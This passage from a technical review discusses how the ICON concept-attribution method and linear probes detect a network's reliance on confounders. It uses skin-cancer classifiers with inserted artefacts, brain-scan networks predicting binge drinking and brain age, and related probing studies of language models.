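These figures understate the effect because they are averages over all the classes, while the artefact appears only on melanomas, so the whole gain comes from one class. The 90% network's gain of 7.0 points means it recognised roughly 60 more melanomas in every hundred because of the artefact. The 40% network recognised about 11 more. The figures rise partly because more of the test melanomas have the artefact. But the gain per melanoma with the artefact was also much larger in the 90% network (about two thirds) than in the 40% network (just over a quarter),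 so reliance on the artefact did increase.

ICON's score for the microscope in the output rose from about 0% in the clean network, which was trained without the artefact, to 43% in the 90% network. These scores are shares of the variance explained by the concepts and classes, not of the total variance. The rise is evidence that ICON can track increasing reliance on a confounder, though there was only one network per percentage.

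After the same rescaling, the scores of the probe and the two kinds of concept vector differed only slightly and inconsistently between the clean network and the 40% network. Without the rescaling, the scores of the probe and one kind of concept vector also rose with the percentage, but most of the rise was between 0% and 10%, where the removal test showed hardly any change.

### Auditing the clean network on correlated pictures

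In another test, Rane and colleagues kept the clean network fixed and changed the auditing dataset. They inserted the microscope into 10% to 90% of the melanomas in the test set, which raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the microscope stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%. An equal share among the 18 concepts and classes would be 5.6%, so an auditor using the probe could easily conclude that the network relied on the microscope.

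The researchers then audited the 40% network for a timestamp that had not appeared in any training set. They added it to more and more of the pictures that had the microscope, which raised the correlation between the two artefacts from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON's score for the timestamp again stayed below 1%, while the probe's score rose with the correlation. The score from one kind of concept vector was about 9% throughout. The score from the other ranged from 0.5% to 11% and changed a lot between nearly identical auditing datasets.

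Both tests assume that the correct score is zero, because a network can't have learned to rely on something absent from its training data. However, such an artefact can still affect the output, as it did in Clark and colleagues' networks. Rane and colleagues could have checked this by adding the microscope to pictures of every class and measuring how the clean network's output changed.

ICON might also miss a real effect when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.94, only about 12% of the microscope's variance is separate from the melanoma label (1 − 0.94²), so an effect of the microscope would look almost the same as an effect of melanoma. ICON would assign the shared part to whichever had the larger weight, probably melanoma in a network that detects it well. At 0.30, 91% of the variance is separate, so the low score there is much better evidence of a small effect.

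Both tests with strong correlations involved only artefacts whose expected score was zero, so a method that always underestimated the scores of correlated concepts would pass them. The missing test is to audit the 90% network on pictures where the microscope is strongly correlated with melanoma, and check that ICON still detects the network's reliance on the microscope.

### Where the two networks diverge

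Rane and colleagues compared six layers of the clean network and the 40% network. The microscope had a visible share in the early layers of both, as expected, since it was present in the pictures. Its share disappeared from the fifth-last layer onwards in the clean network but stayed large up to the output in the 40% network. Examining only one early layer would have given little indication of which network relied on the microscope.

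The simulation supports this interpretation of the layers. Thirteen of its concepts were visible in the pictures but irrelevant to the label. These concepts accounted for 72% to 84% of the true importance at the third-to-last layer but only 1% to 2% at the output, so these networks discarded most of the irrelevant information in the last two steps.

However, the charts for the skin-cancer networks cover only a small part of the activity in the hidden layers. The nine artefacts and nine classes left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer, so a bar that fills half of a hidden layer's chart may represent less than a tenth of that layer's variance. At the output, the unexplained share was about 55% in the clean network and 42% in the 40% network.

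The shortcut may also arise in a different layer from the one where two networks diverge. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained networks in parallel on the same pictures with and without a shortcut, such as a digit in the corner that matched the class. The networks shared some blocks of layers, and only the remaining blocks learned from different versions of the pictures. By changing which blocks were shared, the researchers measured how much each block contributed to the extra errors on clean pictures.

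No single block explained the whole effect. Early blocks contributed mainly by encoding the shortcut, and later blocks by losing features that would have been useful on clean pictures. So the 40% network may have done worse partly because it learned less about melanomas, which a rising share for the microscope would not show. The pattern varied considerably between datasets and architectures, so the results for one VGG-16 and one artefact may not apply to other networks.

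### Binge drinking and sex

The brain-scan networks are a harder test because nobody knows which concepts they use. Rane and colleagues listed 30 concepts, including income, blood pressure, mental health and scanner settings, and audited two kinds of network trained on UK Biobank scans.

The first kind predicted whether middle-aged and older people were binge drinkers. In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) had found that binge drinking was the easiest form of alcohol misuse to predict from young people's brain scans, and had identified sex and recruitment site as confounders. The new network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

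ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the output to sex, more than to any other concept. Once sex was accounted for, the label explained essentially none of the remaining variance. The probe also ranked sex highly, but it identified the label, body-mass index and a history of addiction as relevant too, so it was unclear whether the network had also learned a genuine sign of binge drinking.

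The network's accuracy of 60.0% suggests that recognising sex was enough to achieve it. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23 in this sample. If both groups in each variable are about equally common, predicting binge drinking from sex alone is right (1 + 0.23) ÷ 2 = 61.5% of the time. A network that had learned only to recognise sex, and did so fairly well, would be expected to score slightly below that.

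Rane and colleagues then trained a new network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and its accuracy was only 53.3%. A smaller training set doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because both samples contained about 6,000 people. In the adolescent study, balancing the groups by leaving people out had also reduced accuracy, but Rane, de Man and colleagues attributed that largely to the smaller training set.

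Little of the accuracy remains without the correlation, but this result doesn't show how the original network worked. The remaining 3.3 points above chance are slightly more than two standard errors in a test set of about 1,200 people, so the scans may contain a weak sign of binge drinking. A weak signal would also fit the results of *Exploratory brain-wide analyses predicting binge drinking* (Visontay, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), which predicted later binge drinking from brain scans in two groups of young people with AUROCs of only 0.585 and 0.695.

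### Brain age

The second kind of network estimated a person's age. Researchers are interested in the brain-age gap, the difference between the estimate and the person's actual age, because it might show that disease has aged the brain. If the estimate depended on scanner settings or income, the gap would be misleading. The network's average error was 2.89 years on the 5,000 people in the auditing dataset.

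At the output, ICON attributed 77% of the variance to age and less than 1% to a few other concepts combined. The probe gave high scores to many concepts, with employment status second to age. The output is a single number, the estimated age, and retired people are older, so a probe would detect employment status in the output of any accurate brain-age network, as it would in a list of birth dates.

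Rane and colleagues took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight in total, and tested them in two ways. In the first test, they selected people so that the concept was uncorrelated with age but the range of ages stayed the same. If the network used the concept as a substitute for age, its average error should rise. In the second test, they predicted both the network's output and the concept from age and the other seven concepts. If the errors of the two predictions were correlated, the output depended on the concept in a way that the other variables did not explain.

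| Concept | ICON score | Probe score | Change in error (years) | p-value in second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.004 | 0.001 | not testable | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.010 | < 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | 0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
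| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | not testable | 0.15 |

Each p-value is the highest from five networks trained on different parts of the data. None of the changes in error was significant, and the largest was about 25 days. In the second test, only the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age were significant.

This agreement is encouraging but less clear-cut than it looks. Because Rane and colleagues tested eight concepts, they required a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625, and blood pressure narrowly missed that threshold. Household income, which only the probe ranked highly, would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also didn't test the other 22 concepts, so they would not have noticed a concept that both methods missed.

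The first test could not be run for employment status, the concept on which the methods disagreed most, because some age groups contained no retired people and employment could not be separated from age. The evidence against employment status therefore comes only from the second test, which found no significant difference in estimated age between people who differed in employment but matched on the other variables. This result and the obvious explanation for the probe's score make ICON's answer much more plausible.

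The listed concepts left about 22% of the variance unexplained. At the output of a brain-age network, this is mostly the part of the estimate that doesn't follow actual age, which is closely related to the brain-age gap. The listed concepts other than age explained less than 1% of the total variance, or at most about a twentieth of what age left over. So ICON found little evidence that these concepts cause the gap, but it didn't establish that disease does. The gap could also come from random errors, a concept missing from the list or a nonlinear relationship.

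Rane and colleagues trained a binge-drinking network with the same architecture as the brain-age network, so the role of sex can be compared across the two tasks. By ICON's estimate, sex explained about 46% of the variance in the binge-drinking network's output but less than 0.1% in the brain-age network's. The probe ranked sex second after age in the brain-age network, probably because sex and age correlate at about 0.3 in this sample. The comparison is less strict than Yang and Kim's because the scans came from partly different people, but here too the concept's role depended on the label.

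### When a network uses both correlated concepts

ICON's rule for shared variance works well when one of two correlated concepts is irrelevant. It can be misleading when both matter. In the invented example, let the unit respond to both artefacts, which still have a correlation of 0.6:

h = 0.5 × microscope + 0.4 × timestamp + noise.

The correlation with h is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74 for the microscope and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 for the timestamp. Because the microscope comes first, it is credited with 0.74², or 55%, of the variance in h. The timestamp is credited only with the 10% that it adds, although the unit responds to it almost as strongly. Averaging over both orders would give 35% for the microscope and 30% for the timestamp.

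This is a particular problem when comparing networks. If a second network had weights of 0.4 and 0.5, ICON's score for the microscope would be 10% rather than 55%. The two networks' reliance on the microscope would differ only slightly, but a researcher would conclude that the first relied on it far more. Rane and colleagues present the rule as a convention that reduces false positives in screening, and acknowledge that shared variance can't be uniquely assigned. Their method also reports the weights within each mixture, so a user can see which concepts overlap.

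*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that it should be impossible to estimate the importance of one variable among several that are perfectly correlated. For example, if every picture with a microscope has a timestamp and no other picture does, no rule can determine from the auditing dataset which of the two the network uses. The researcher would need new pictures with only one of them.

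Including the label can hide shortcuts in a similar way. Suppose a network estimates age by adding two unrelated signs, each with a correlation of 0.6 with age. Its output then has a correlation of 0.85 with age but only 0.71 with each sign. Age therefore comes first and gets 72% of the variance, leaving 28% for the two signs, even though they fully determine the output. If the signs were scanner settings, ICON's result would make the network look much better than it is. In the real brain-age network, the other concepts got less than 1%, compared with 28% in this example, so the listed concepts are unlikely to have had such a large hidden role.

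### Nonlinear and missing concepts

ICON, like a linear probe, can miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. Rane, de Man and colleagues found a related problem. After they used a linear method to remove sex and recruitment site from brain measurements, some nonlinear models could still detect these confounders. ICON would count the nonlinear part of a concept as unexplained, along with everything that isn't on the list, and it can't yet separate the two.

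A missing concept may also inflate the score of a listed one. In the first invented example, the timestamp gets 23% if the network relies on the microscope but the list contains only the timestamp. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend including every annotated concept, and ICON's error in the simulation hardly changed when they increased the number of concepts from 5 to 100. They also recommend confirming any result with a further test, because ICON observes the network without intervening on it.

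### How much correlation probes tolerate

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that probes were more robust than the skin-cancer results suggest. They generated sentences with four known concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and domain) and trained probes on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They varied the correlation between two concept values, for instance by making more of the scientific sentences positive. The probes recovered the concepts about equally well at correlations up to 0.5 and did worse above that.

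The two results are compatible because the tests were different. Mueller and colleagues introduced the correlation only into the sentences used to train the probes, then tested the probes on sentences without it. A probe for "science" that had learned to detect positive sentiment instead would have done badly on those test sentences. In the skin-cancer experiment, the training and test pictures had the same correlation, so a probe for the microscope could score well by detecting melanoma.

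The language models also probably encoded all four concepts clearly, whereas the clean skin-cancer network seems to have discarded information about the microscope before its last layers. A probe gains less from relying on a correlated concept when the target concept is easy to detect. The amount of data may matter too. Mueller and colleagues had a pool of 382,459 training sentences, while Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had only 100 examples per concept. Their probes separated these 100 perfectly, so training did little to make the probes rely on the concept rather than on whatever accompanied it.

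Even when researchers can find a concept accurately, they may not be able to change it on its own. Mueller and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the feature most closely associated with each concept, then increased that feature's activation. This often changed other concepts, even when the correlation in the training data was only 0.1.

A simple way to improve a probe audit is therefore to test the probe on examples in which the concept is unrelated to the label and the other concepts. For an inserted artefact such as the microscope, this only requires adding it equally often to every class. It would often be impossible for the brain scans, as it was for employment status.
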